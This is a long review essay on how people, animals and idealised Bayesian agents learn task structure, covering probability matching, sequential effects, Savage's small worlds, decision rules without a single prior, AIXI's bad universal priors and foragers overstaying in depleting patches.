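Earlier studies of such machines had concluded that people explore badly, sometimes too little and sometimes too much. In the independent room, Acuña and Schrater counted a play as under-exploration if the player stayed with the machine that had the better record when, assuming independence, they should have tried the neglected one. The structure-learning model predicted most of these plays, which makes sense because someone who suspects that the machines are coupled has less to gain from trying the neglected one.

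Over-exploration, where people played a machine that was clearly worse and about which they had nothing left to learn, was harder to explain. The structure-learning model predicted these plays poorly, though better than its rivals did.

The most specific support for the structure-learning model comes from plays where it predicts one machine and both fixed-structure models predict the other. People chose the machine predicted by the structure-learning model on almost all of these plays, which tended to come early in a room, when the structure was still uncertain.

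None of the models could account for 9.4% of the choices. In most of these cases, people kept playing the worse machine although the evidence favoured the other. Acuña and Schrater suggest that people may have forgotten some results or suspected that the payout probabilities were changing. The screen displayed each machine's record, so forgetting isn't a very convincing explanation unless people ignored the display. The experiment did not test whether people expected the probabilities to change.

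The model also had an advantage over the participants, because it considered only the two structures that the experimenters had used. In natural conditions an agent isn't given such a list, and where its candidate structures come from is a separate problem. Uncertainty about structure is common in these conditions. Foragers, for example, face it when they don't know how patches of food differ. *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026) recreates this situation for children and adults.

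### Matching the odds

A wrong belief about task structure might also explain probability matching, an older puzzle. Suppose a light appears at random on the left in 70% of trials and on the right in 30%, and people guess the side each time. Always guessing left is correct 70% of the time, but many people guess left on about 70% of the trials and right on the rest. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) show in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* that matching is correct on only $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ of the trials. In general, guessing left with probability $x$ is correct with probability $0.3+0.4x$, so every guess of "right" lowers the expected score.

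The calculation is correct only if the trials are independent. If the light follows a repeating pattern, such as left, left, right, then someone who knows the pattern is always correct and also guesses left two thirds of the time. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) compares what a person can gain and lose by looking for a pattern. With the light on the left two thirds of the time, always guessing left gives 67% correct, matching without a pattern gives 56%, and knowing the pattern gives 100%. Someone who looks for a pattern instead of always guessing left can therefore gain 33 percentage points or lose 11. If people who look for patterns match until they find one, and find it quickly when it exists, the search is worthwhile as long as at least one sequence in four has a pattern.

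Feher da Silva and Baldo also simulated the evolution of artificial animals that used small neural networks to predict repeating sequences. Animals that could learn their pattern predicted it almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, these animals' guesses matched the frequencies of the outcomes. They scored lower than animals whose patterns had been too long to learn, which always guessed the more likely outcome. But each animal specialized in a single pattern, so the simulation doesn't show how an animal that can learn many patterns would handle a random sequence.

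The psychologists Koehler and James pointed out a gap in this defence of matching. The light appears on one side or the other whatever the person guesses, so people could always guess left while looking for a pattern, and lose nothing. Someone who suspects a pattern has a reason to watch closely, but has a reason to guess "right" only when they think right is now the more likely side.

Green, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*, argue that people may be in this position. They showed that an optimal learner that always picks the option it considers best can end up matching if it starts with plausible but false beliefs about how the outcomes arise. In a simplified case, a learner who is certain that outcomes usually repeat should always guess whatever came last. Its guesses then copy the random sequence one step late, so it guesses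 left 70% of the time, as often as the light appears there, and is correct 58% of the time. An observer would see matching, although the learner never guesses at random. But if the learner kept count, it would soon discover that left is still more likely after the light has appeared on the right. A false belief can therefore produce matching for long only if the evidence does not quickly correct it.

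Green and colleagues also gave people cues that suggested different processes behind the outcomes, but kept the outcome statistics the same. People's choices changed strongly and in the predicted directions. When the context made clear that the outcomes were independent, participants shifted sharply towards the better option (Medical Xpress, 2010). This is good evidence that beliefs about structure affect matching, but it doesn't establish how much of the matching in ordinary experiments comes from such beliefs.

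Other experiments suggest that people match only in some conditions. Saldana and colleagues had people choose between two or three shapes for money over 240 trials. The best shape paid 70% of the time. People chose it about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials and more often after that, and the increase was larger with three shapes. In a very similar task, Guinea baboons mostly chose the best shape whether there were two shapes or three, as long as mistakes meant no reward. Saldana and colleagues conclude that always choosing the best option takes less effort than matching, and that people match when it is easy to look for patterns.

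But people also match when there can hardly be a pattern to find. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which participants were told that a ten-sided die had seven green faces and three red ones, and had to guess the results of ten rolls all at once. Many still matched. It is hard to attribute this to a false model of the task, because the instructions explained its full structure and there was no sequence to study. Participants may have turned the expected number of each colour into a list of guesses. Some people who match recognise, when asked afterwards, that always choosing the likelier option is better.

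Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much each possible cause reduces performance. They analysed the guesses of 84 young adults with a learning model that includes looking for patterns, exploring and giving recent results more weight. They estimated that 85% of the participants looked for patterns, typically thinking that each outcome depended on one or two earlier ones. Looking for patterns reduced performance by only 6%, compared with 19% for exploration and 13% for recency, the tendency to give old results too little weight.

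The exploration is puzzling because people saw where the reward was whichever side they chose, so trying the less common side taught them nothing extra. Models of this kind usually represent exploration as a tendency to choose at random. The 19% may therefore include lapses of attention, or strategies that the model doesn't contain, as well as deliberate attempts to learn. The estimates still make it unlikely that people score below the maximum mainly because they look for patterns.

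### Expecting the world to change

Giving recent results more weight is a mistake if the probabilities are fixed, but it is sensible if they change. Yu and Cohen (2008) used this idea in *Sequential effects* to explain a habit seen in many simple experiments. Participants press one button for a small "o" and another for a large "O". They respond faster when a stimulus continues a run of repetitions or alternations, and slower when it breaks the run, even though the order is random.

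Yu and Cohen compared two beliefs that people might have about the chance that the next stimulus repeats the last one. In the fixed model, this chance is unknown but constant. In the changing model, it stays the same from one trial to the next with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps to a new random value. Let $P_t$ be the predicted probability of a repetition on trial $t$, and let $x_t$ be 1 if a repetition occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If all new values are equally likely, the best prediction under the changing model is approximately

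$$P_{t+1}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)+\tfrac{1}{3}\alpha x_t+\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha P_t$$

Each new trial shifts the prediction, and the influence of older trials fades exponentially.

Yu and Cohen estimated from people's responses that $\alpha$ was 0.77. With this value, someone who starts with a prediction of 0.5 and sees four repetitions should expect another with a probability of about 0.75. A single alternation then brings the prediction back to about 0.50. Under the fixed model, four repetitions have a large effect only near the beginning. After 800 trials, half of them repetitions, another four would raise the prediction only to about 0.502. If people hold the fixed model, the effect of recent runs should therefore fade during the experiment. Yu and Cohen found that it was just as strong in the second half of the session as in the first, as the changing model predicts.

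An $\alpha$ of 0.77 means that people expect changes very often, about once every four trials. Yu and Cohen argue that random sequences are rare in nature, where regularities last for a while and then change. But they inferred $\alpha$ from the behaviour it is supposed to explain and did not measure how quickly natural regularities change. The researchers who studied tilted lines, by contrast, could compare people's apparent prior with edges in photographs.

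Another difficulty is that an agent could follow the exponential formula without any belief about change, even though the formula is a good approximation to Bayesian inference in a changing world. Yu and Cohen note that a simple leaky memory, in which old inputs gradually fade, does the same calculation. In their data, the relationship between predictions and response times looked slightly more regular for the simple formula than for the full Bayesian model.

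*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* presents a rival explanation in which maintaining precise beliefs takes mental resources. An agent that limits its use of these resources also forgets old observations exponentially, even if it knows that the world is stable. In the paper's experiment, people's predictions kept fluctuating with recent events although the probabilities were fixed, at values between 0.05 and 0.95. One version of the model also reproduced cases in which an earlier stimulus made people less likely to predict that stimulus again. If this explanation is correct, people may have the right model of the task and be limited only by their memory.

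### Does the subject really hold the model?

To show that a subject holds a certain model, we need evidence beyond the choices that suggested it. We could test whether the same people do better when the model is true. Saldana and colleagues report that people who match on random sequences tend to be more accurate when there really is a pattern. We would expect this if they had been looking for one, though people could also differ in how much effort they make.

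Researchers can also change the supposed belief and see whether the behaviour follows. Green and colleagues did this with cues. In *Learning Patterns in Noise*, Schüür, Tam and Maloney (2013) did it with experience. Their 25 participants pressed a left or right button to match the side where the Sesame Street character Elmo appeared. Before and after training, the order of sides was random, with repetitions and alternations equally common. During training, the probability of a repetition changed on 18% of trials, and the word "CHANGE" appeared on the screen each time. The new probabilities usually favoured repetitions for one group and alternations for the other.

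Before training, people responded faster to alternations. Afterwards, the group trained on alternations still did, but the other group no longer did and was, if anything, slightly faster on repetitions. A memory that fades over a few trials can't explain this difference, which depended on what people had experienced many trials earlier. Training still affected what people expected in the final test.

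Schüür and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people believe in a changing world. But both of their groups trained in a changing world and differed only in which kind of sequence was more common, so the result could also come from a slowly learned preference for repetitions or alternations, combined with an ordinary fading memory. A more direct test would compare people trained in a changing world with people trained in a stable one. If a belief in change causes the effects of recent runs, long experience of a stable sequence should weaken them. Yu and Cohen show that a simple procedure can learn the rate of change from the sequence alone. Yet according to Schüür and colleagues, an earlier experiment found these effects even after more than 4,000 random trials. Either people keep the belief despite a great deal of evidence against it, or something else causes the effects.

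## What if the possible task structures cannot be listed?

Outside Acuña and Schrater's experiment, a slot-machine player might wonder whether the machines are coupled, but also whether the payouts drift, whether a machine pays less after a win, or whether someone is adjusting both machines. To learn the structure optimally, the player needs a prior over all these possibilities. A player who is unsure which prior to use could put a prior over the priors, but that one needs a justification too. Bayes' rule can't justify the choice, because it supplies neither the list of structures nor their starting probabilities.

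### Small and large worlds

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gave the best-known justification for maximising expected utility with a personal prior, and he recognised this difficulty. He describes a cook with five good eggs in a bowl, who can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so there are two states. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage includes that uncertainty and the two states become four. If a spoiled omelette would force another decision about breakfast, he replaces "break it into the bowl" with several complete plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelette is spoiled.

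If this method were taken to its limit, a person would choose one plan for the rest of their life, covering every detail and every possible state of the world. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. He proposes that people apply the theory to a "small world", a problem that they have artificially cut down until they can think it through in advance. He has no general criteria for where to cut, and suspects that the choice depends on judgement and experience.

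A bad cut can distort the probabilities of someone who is perfectly consistent. Savage discusses a man named Jones who might win a convertible in a lottery. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer has a probability of 1/2, and the car is worth 3 to him in a sunny summer but only 1 in a wet one. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny is worth 1.5, and one that wins it if the summer is wet is worth 0.5. If Jones describes the problem as a small world in which "a convertible" is a prize with a fixed value, his choices imply that sun has a probability of 0.75. Savage's general formula for the implied probability of an event $B$ is

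$$Q(B)=\frac{P(B)\,E[h-g\mid B]}{E[h-g]}$$

where $P$ is the person's probability in the full problem, and $h$ and $g$ are the values of a better and a worse prize. $Q$ equals $P$ only if the difference between the prizes is worth the same on average whether or not $B$ happens. Savage thought that people would rarely make this mistake, but he could find no practical test for it, which he called "ground for caution".

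*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that Bayesian decision theory belongs only in small worlds, which *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) defines as worlds in which it is always feasible to look before you leap. Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. As Binmore reads Savage, a person arrives at a sensible prior by imagining every possible course of events, asking what they would believe after each one, and adjusting the answers until they are consistent. The prior then summarises those answers, and the person can use Bayes' rule to recover them instead of remembering them all.

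Someone who hasn't gone through this process has less reason to trust the rule. If something happens that they never considered, they may do better to rethink the problem than to update. This reading is partly a reconstruction, but it fits an episode Binmore describes, in which the economist Maurice Allais caught Savage giving inconsistent answers and Savage revised them.

*Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* contrasts designing a tin can with designing a flight control system. The maker of a can may be able to show that no other design uses less tin. The designer of a flight control system can't prove that a design is optimal, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. Even so, some flight control systems are clearly better than others.

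### Choosing without a single prior

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an action when an agent can list the possible structures but has no good reason for any particular prior. Suppose an animal arrives on an island where the fruit trees may stand in groups, fruit at unpredictable times, or follow a seasonal cycle. It can search for fruit (A), eat grass (B), or graze near the trees (C). The table gives the expected payoff of each action under each structure. Regret is how far an action's payoff falls below the best payoff available under the same structure.

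| Action | Groups | Unpredictable | Cycle | Equal-weight average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6.00 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.67 | 3 | 3 |

Action A has the highest equal-weight average payoff, B has the best worst case, and C has the smallest maximum regret. The animal could therefore know every payoff in the table and still have no single optimal action.

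Equal weights depend on how someone divides up the list, even though they seem neutral. If the trees could be unpredictable in two ways, with the same payoffs in both, there are four structures instead of three. The averages become 4.5 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so C is now best, although the island hasn't changed. Binmore makes a similar objection to every rule that derives a prior from the list of states alone. Someone who knows nothing about how likely the states are can hardly be certain the list is right.

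Judging by the worst case can mean ignoring evidence. Savage describes an example by Hodges and Lehmann in which a person watches a coin land many times and then announces a number $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. They pay a fine of $(1-\hat p)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $\hat p^2$ if it is tails. If the true probability of heads is $p$, the expected fine is

$$(\hat p-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

For a fair coin, the second term is 1/4, so no rule can guarantee an expected fine below that. Always announcing 1/2 guarantees exactly 1/4, and no other rule does as well in the worst case. The person should therefore announce 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row.

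Regret avoids this absurdity because it leaves out the second term, which the person can't influence. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, a person following the rule with the smallest maximum regret announces about 0.95. But the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the others this criterion favours. On the island, suppose the animal could also wait for the seasonal fruit (D), with payoffs of 0, 0 and 12. The largest regrets are then 6 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 12 for D. Adding D means the animal should choose A instead of C, even though it rejects D. Savage compares this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". He had proposed the regret criterion himself, but he considered it a rule of thumb at best.

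Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, let the agent keep a set of priors. They motivate this with an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior can explain this, since a person who thinks the chance of black in the second urn is less than 1/2 must think the chance of red is more than 1/2. But if the person considers a range of mixtures and judges each bet by the least favourable one, both bets on the second urn look worse than those on the first.

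Maxmin expected utility applies this idea to any decision. With a set $C$ of priors, the agent chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{P\in C}\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a).$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person ranks actions this way exactly when their preferences satisfy five conditions. Three are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in preference, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The fourth is that mixing the same certain outcome into two options doesn't reverse the preference between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that if a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, letting a fair coin pick the colour to bet on in the unknown urn gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

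On the island, the choice depends on how wide the set of priors is. If the set contains every prior that gives each structure a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the lowest expected payoff is $18\varepsilon$ for A, 4 for B and $3+8\varepsilon$ for C. The animal should choose B if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.125, C if it is between 0.125 and 0.3, and A if it is above 0.3. So the criterion can agree with any of the other three criteria, and the agent has to justify a set of priors instead of a single one. The theorem shows how to recover the set from someone's preferences, but it doesn't determine which set they should have.

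*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that every prior supports from choices that also depend on caution. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, C does better than B under every prior, so the animal has a solid reason not to live on grass. But A does better than C under some priors and worse under others. Maxmin chooses C over A only because it compares each option under its least favourable prior.

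Binmore raises a more basic objection, that people who fail to make their beliefs consistent may not end up with a set of well-formed priors at all. He suggests that an agent who has just met an unforeseen event should give each new possibility a lower probability based on the old events it contains, and an upper probability based on the old events that contain it. If an urn has 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion, white gets a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The agent then values a gamble using an average of the two. This lets the agent continue after a surprise, but the agent still has to work out what the new possibilities are.

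### Would a broad enough prior solve the problem?

One could try to avoid surprises by leaving nothing out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could describe. Their setting has the following assumptions:

- The environments are all those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. What the agent observes can depend on its past actions but not on its future ones.
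- The prior gives every such environment a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most one.
- The agent has finitely many actions and possible observations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum.
- The agent always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No program can do this calculation exactly.

The usual prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that it matters more for an agent that acts.

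Their proof starts from any policy $\pi$ that a program can carry out, and any ordinary universal prior, whose overall predictions they write as $\xi$. They then define a trap environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, its observations in $\nu$ have the same probabilities as under $\xi$. After its first departure from $\pi$, it gets a reward of 0 forever. They combine the two into a "dogmatic" prior:

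$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

This prior still gives every environment a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. The agent therefore continues to assign the trap probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because the agent gets nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ whenever the expected value of doing so is more than $\varepsilon$.

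If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure of the trap. It could keep playing a slot machine that it expects to pay once in fifty plays, although the one beside it pays every time. The agent updates its beliefs correctly, acts optimally given its prior, and learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it never takes the action that would show it was wrong. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is even a universal prior under which all policies are equally good, because the agent believes that its actions don't affect what happens while it is alive.

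Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't use a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, treats this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when the set includes all the environments defined above, so it can't rule out even the worst policies. Any rival that might beat a policy must at some point choose a different action. One of the environments leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for anything else. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. The environment in the proof is a simple POMDP with finitely many states, so much smaller sets have the same problem.

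These results don't mean that every broad prior leads to bad behaviour. The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machine used to define it unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that it translate easily to and from a reference machine, but someone would have to choose that reference, and the requirement might not exclude much. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and if $\pi$ is simple, the reverse translation can be short too.

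The agent does do well in some cases. If it cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because the prospect of later losses doesn't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent also approaches the best possible performance in fully observable environments where it can always return to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead. Mistakes in these environments are never permanent, whereas an animal can make one that gets it killed by a predator.

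Adding exploration generally helps, but it has risks. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp whose average shortfall from the optimum goes to zero whichever machine defines its prior. To achieve this, it has to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by falling into a trap it cannot leave, since a low reward is then the best available. A better defence of a particular prior may be its record. Binmore accepts priors in statistics when similar ones have worked in similar problems, and one could defend an animal's prior in the same way. That defence is weaker when the animal meets a structure unlike those it or its ancestors have faced.

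### When the right model is too hard to use

Even an agent with a good prior may be unable to do the calculation. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that complex tasks force the brain to use simplified generative models, and that these simplifications cause much of the behavioural variability that researchers usually attribute to noise in the nervous system.

They begin with a politician who gets approval ratings from two polling companies every week. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100, so the best estimate gives the first a weight of 0.9. A politician who assumes that the samples are equally large takes the plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the week-to-week standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and about 2.6 for the plain average. The politician does the same calculation every week without error, so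 the extra variation comes entirely from the wrong assumption about sample sizes.

The effect can be much larger in vision. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors for telling whether a striped patch was tilted 5 degrees one way or the other, with a little noise in each pixel. One detector was designed for the correct stripe width and the other for stripes half as wide. The second detector's responses varied 54 times as much, so more than 98% of their variability came from the wrong design. Neither detector's responses would have varied without the pixel noise, so in this example the wrong design only amplified existing noise.

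In harder tasks, a simplified model can cause errors even without internal noise. A program that recognises handwritten digits may approximate all the rotated versions of a 2 by a few simple shapes, and then mistake a clear rotated 2 for a 3. Beck and colleagues give two reasons why such simplifications are unavoidable. First, some generative models are too complicated to specify. For example, someone who didn't know that cars can be convertibles might not know how to classify the first one they saw. Second, some models are easy to write down but take too long to use. Smells combine roughly additively, but the time needed to work out which of many thousands are present, using about a thousand types of receptor, grows exponentially with the number of possible smells.

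This argument makes a convincing case that people need to approximate, but it doesn't establish how much of their variability comes from approximation. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, compared many models of people's choices and attributed most of the variability to noisy estimates of the priors and variability in the decision process. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reports that the main source is inference, rather than the senses or the choice of action. That supports Beck and colleagues' account of where the errors arise, but inference could vary because of noise as well as a wrong model.

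Beck and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two explanations. An experimenter could make moving dots and moving striped patches equally informative about speed, then have people judge the speed of each. People should be equally precise with both if internal noise limits their performance, but less precise with the dots if their visual system relies on a model that suits stripes better than dots.

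## Why do foragers stay too long in a depleting patch?

Many species, including humans, stay in a patch longer than the standard calculation of the best time to leave, which researchers call overharvesting. A patch is a concentrated source of food that runs down as the animal uses it, such as a berry bush. Noise and a wrong model can be hard to tell apart even when everyone agrees on the observer's goal, and foraging adds a third possibility, that the animal values something besides the food researchers are counting. Researchers have proposed all three to explain when animals leave a patch.

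### The marginal value theorem

The standard calculation is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Suppose a forager that stays in a patch for time $t$ collects a total of $g(t)$, and then needs time $T$ to reach the next patch. If all patches are alike, its long-run reward rate is

$$R(t)=\frac{g(t)}{T+t}.$$

This rate rises at first, because a longer stay spreads the cost of the journey over more food. It falls later, because the patch is running out. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

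$$g'(t^*)=\frac{g(t^*)}{T+t^*}=R(t^*).$$

The left side is how fast the patch is yielding food when the forager leaves, and the right side is the average rate over the whole cycle of travelling and eating. The forager should therefore leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to this average. If patches differ, it should leave each one at the same rate of gain, which means staying longer in the rich ones.

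Take a patch where $g(t)=10(1-e^{-t/5})$, with time in minutes. It holds 10 units of food and yields 2 units per minute at first. The condition for leaving becomes

$$e^{t/5}=1+\frac{T+t}{5}.$$

When the journey takes 5 minutes, the best stay is about 5.7 minutes, and the forager averages 0.64 units per minute. When the journey takes 10 minutes, the best stay rises to about 7.5 minutes.

Suppose the journey takes 5 minutes but an observer finds that a forager stays for 7.5 on average. The forager may believe that the journey takes 10 minutes. It may know the true travel time but dislike leaving as much as it would dislike losing 2.2 units of food. Or it may be unable to time its departures precisely. If each stay ends 3.7 minutes earlier or later than the forager intended, with equal probability, the best stay to aim for is 7.5 minutes, because always leaving 3.7 minutes before the optimum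 would lower the reward rate by 25%, while always leaving 3.7 minutes after it would lower it by only 8%. A wrong belief, an unusual utility function and poor timing would therefore all produce the same average stay.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions about the situation:

- The forager maximises food per unit of time over an indefinitely long period.
- It knows how quickly patches run down and how long travel takes, and neither changes.
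- It cannot choose which patch comes next.

Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025) call it strict and unrealistic to assume that an environment's statistics never change and that a forager has a perfect internal model of them (*Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*). A forager that breaks the theorem's rule may therefore be making a mistake, or it may be in a situation the theorem doesn't describe.

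### How far foragers overstay

Some of the clearest measurements come from Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*. Eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press delivered less than the one before. A rat could leave the patch by poking its nose into the back of the box, which started a delay representing travel. It could then press a second, fully replenished lever. The rats stayed longer when the patch started richer, and about 1.9 presses longer when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10. Both changes are in the direction the theorem predicts, but the rats still made about 3.4 presses too many per patch.

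In another of their experiments, the first press gave 90 microlitres, each later press gave 8 less, and every press and journey took 10 seconds. Leaving after four presses gives the highest reward rate. The rats overstayed by about 4.4 presses on average across this condition and a scaled-up version of it. Making eight presses instead of four lowers the reward rate by about 12%. The forager in the worked example that misjudges its travel time loses only about 2%, so it would have much more trouble noticing its error.

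People also stay too long in many tasks. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed the rats' data along with data from two computer games, in which 39 people collected milk and 29 collected berries. All three groups stayed too long on average.

Not all foragers overharvest, though. In Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, people searched computer displays for targets that paid money, and 18 gerbils collected food from two spouts. Half of the people typically went about 10 seconds without a reward before they left, and the other half about 4 seconds. The longer people stayed, the less they earned, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.65 in two groups of participants. The gerbils, and the people who didn't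 overharvest, responded to falling rewards roughly as they should under the theorem.

### What the forager may not know

A forager that has just arrived often can't tell whether the patch is rich or poor. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, work out what an ideal Bayesian forager should do. In their simplest case, patches run down so slowly that the forager can ignore depletion. Food items turn up at random, at an average rate of $\lambda_H$ in rich patches and $\lambda_L$ in poor ones. After $K$ finds in time $t$, the forager's belief is

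$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rich})}{P(\text{poor})}=\ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}+K\ln\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_L}-(\lambda_H-\lambda_L)\,t,$$

where $p_H$ is the proportion of rich patches. Each find is evidence for a rich patch, and time spent waiting is evidence for a poor one.

Suppose rich patches yield two items per minute, poor ones yield one, and both are equally common. A forager that finds two items in its first two minutes, the average for a poor patch, should still put the chance that the patch is rich at 35%. If it finds four, the average for a rich patch, it should put the chance at only 68%. It therefore tends to overestimate poor patches and underestimate rich ones. In patches that run down, each find is evidence that the patch started rich, but it also leaves less food to find.

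As a result, Kilpatrick and colleagues' ideal forager stays too long in poor patches and leaves rich ones too early by the theorem's standard. It does as well as its information allows, and the theorem's forager does better only because it knows more. But this explains overstaying only in poor patches. In one of Kane and colleagues' experiments, rats still overstayed by about two presses after five days of training, even though every patch started with the same amount. Uncertainty about which kind of patch they were in can't be the reason.

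People may also be unsure about the task's structure, such as what kinds of patch exist. In *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity*, Harhen and Bornstein analysed data from 116 people who dug for gems on planets whose mines ran down quickly, slowly or at a rate in between. Participants weren't told that planets differed. Each planet was followed by one of the same type 80% of the time.

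In Harhen and Bornstein's model, the forager sorts planets into types as it goes. After $t-1$ planets, it gives an existing type with $N$ members a prior probability of $N/(t-1+\alpha)$ and a completely new type a probability of $\alpha/(t-1+\alpha)$. A larger $\alpha$ means that the forager more readily assumes a new type. It then updates these probabilities from how quickly the mine is running down. It stays as long as

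$$r\,\hat d>\gamma\,\bar R\,h,$$

where $r$ is the last reward, $\hat d$ is the proportion of it that the forager expects next time, $\bar R$ is the average reward rate so far and $h$ is the time one dig takes. The factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of leaving, and it reduces it more when the forager is less certain about the planet's type. In the worked example, a constant $\gamma$ of 0.8 would lengthen the best-looking stay from 5.7 to 6.9 minutes.

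In *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (2023), Harhen and Bornstein argue that overharvesting can come from rational inference combined with discounting that adapts to uncertainty. In their experiment, where the patches were planets, people overstayed on poor and middling planets but not reliably on rich ones, and they overstayed less in the last two blocks than in the first two. They also took longer over their first decision when the planet's type had changed, which suggests that they had noticed the types. Harhen and Bornstein's model predicted how long people stayed more accurately than two models without structure learning.

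The evidence that people learned the patch types is stronger than the evidence that their discounting was rational. Harhen and Bornstein take the idea of rational discounting from theoretical work showing that an agent with an inaccurate model can benefit from planning less far ahead, but they don't derive $\gamma$ as the best response to this task. Overstaying would also shrink with practice if people were only learning how long travel takes.

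When the environment can change, a forager that gets little food from a patch also can't be sure whether it was unlucky or food has become scarcer everywhere. Webb and colleagues studied this with mice that ran between two reward ports on a track 1 or 4 metres long. Rewards at each port became rarer with time, at one of four speeds, and the experimenters varied how irregularly they came. When rewards were fairly regular, the mice adjusted their stays as the theorem predicts, and models based on the theorem described their behaviour better than simple rules such as leaving after a fixed time, number of rewards, or wait since the last reward. When rewards were very irregular, the best model combined Bayesian estimates of the current conditions with a prior that shifted with experience.

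One of Webb and colleagues' models assumes that a mouse follows the theorem using its own estimates of travel time and depletion, which may be wrong. Because the researchers fitted those estimates to how long the mouse stayed in each patch, the fit alone doesn't show that the mouse holds those beliefs. Even the true travel time is open to interpretation, because mice groom and explore between patches. The researchers based it on the fastest tenth of journeys and report that their results hold for a wide range of other choices. But if a mouse grooms after every visit, it spends longer between patches than those journeys take, so its best stay is also longer.

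### What the forager may want

Kane and colleagues designed their other experiments to distinguish between explanations based on what rats value. Rats may dislike leaving, as in the worked example. Doubling the size of a reward may less than double its value to them, so the large first reward in a fresh patch is less attractive than its size suggests. Or they may prefer early rewards, which would favour staying because the next press in the current patch brings a reward soon, while the rewards of a new patch come only after the journey.

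In the "scale" experiment, the researchers doubled every reward and every delay. The theorem predicts no change in behaviour because the rates stay the same. In another experiment, they moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it but kept each press at 15 seconds, which also leaves the rates unchanged. The table compares what each explanation predicts for these experiments and for a third, in which the animal learns the patch's type on arrival.

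| Explanation | Rewards and delays doubled | Delay moved before the reward | Patch type shown on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of leaving | no longer stay | no change | no change |
| Large rewards worth proportionally less | longer stay | no change | no change |
| Preference for early rewards | longer stay | shorter stay | no change |
| Uncertainty about patch type | no change | no change | closer to the theorem |
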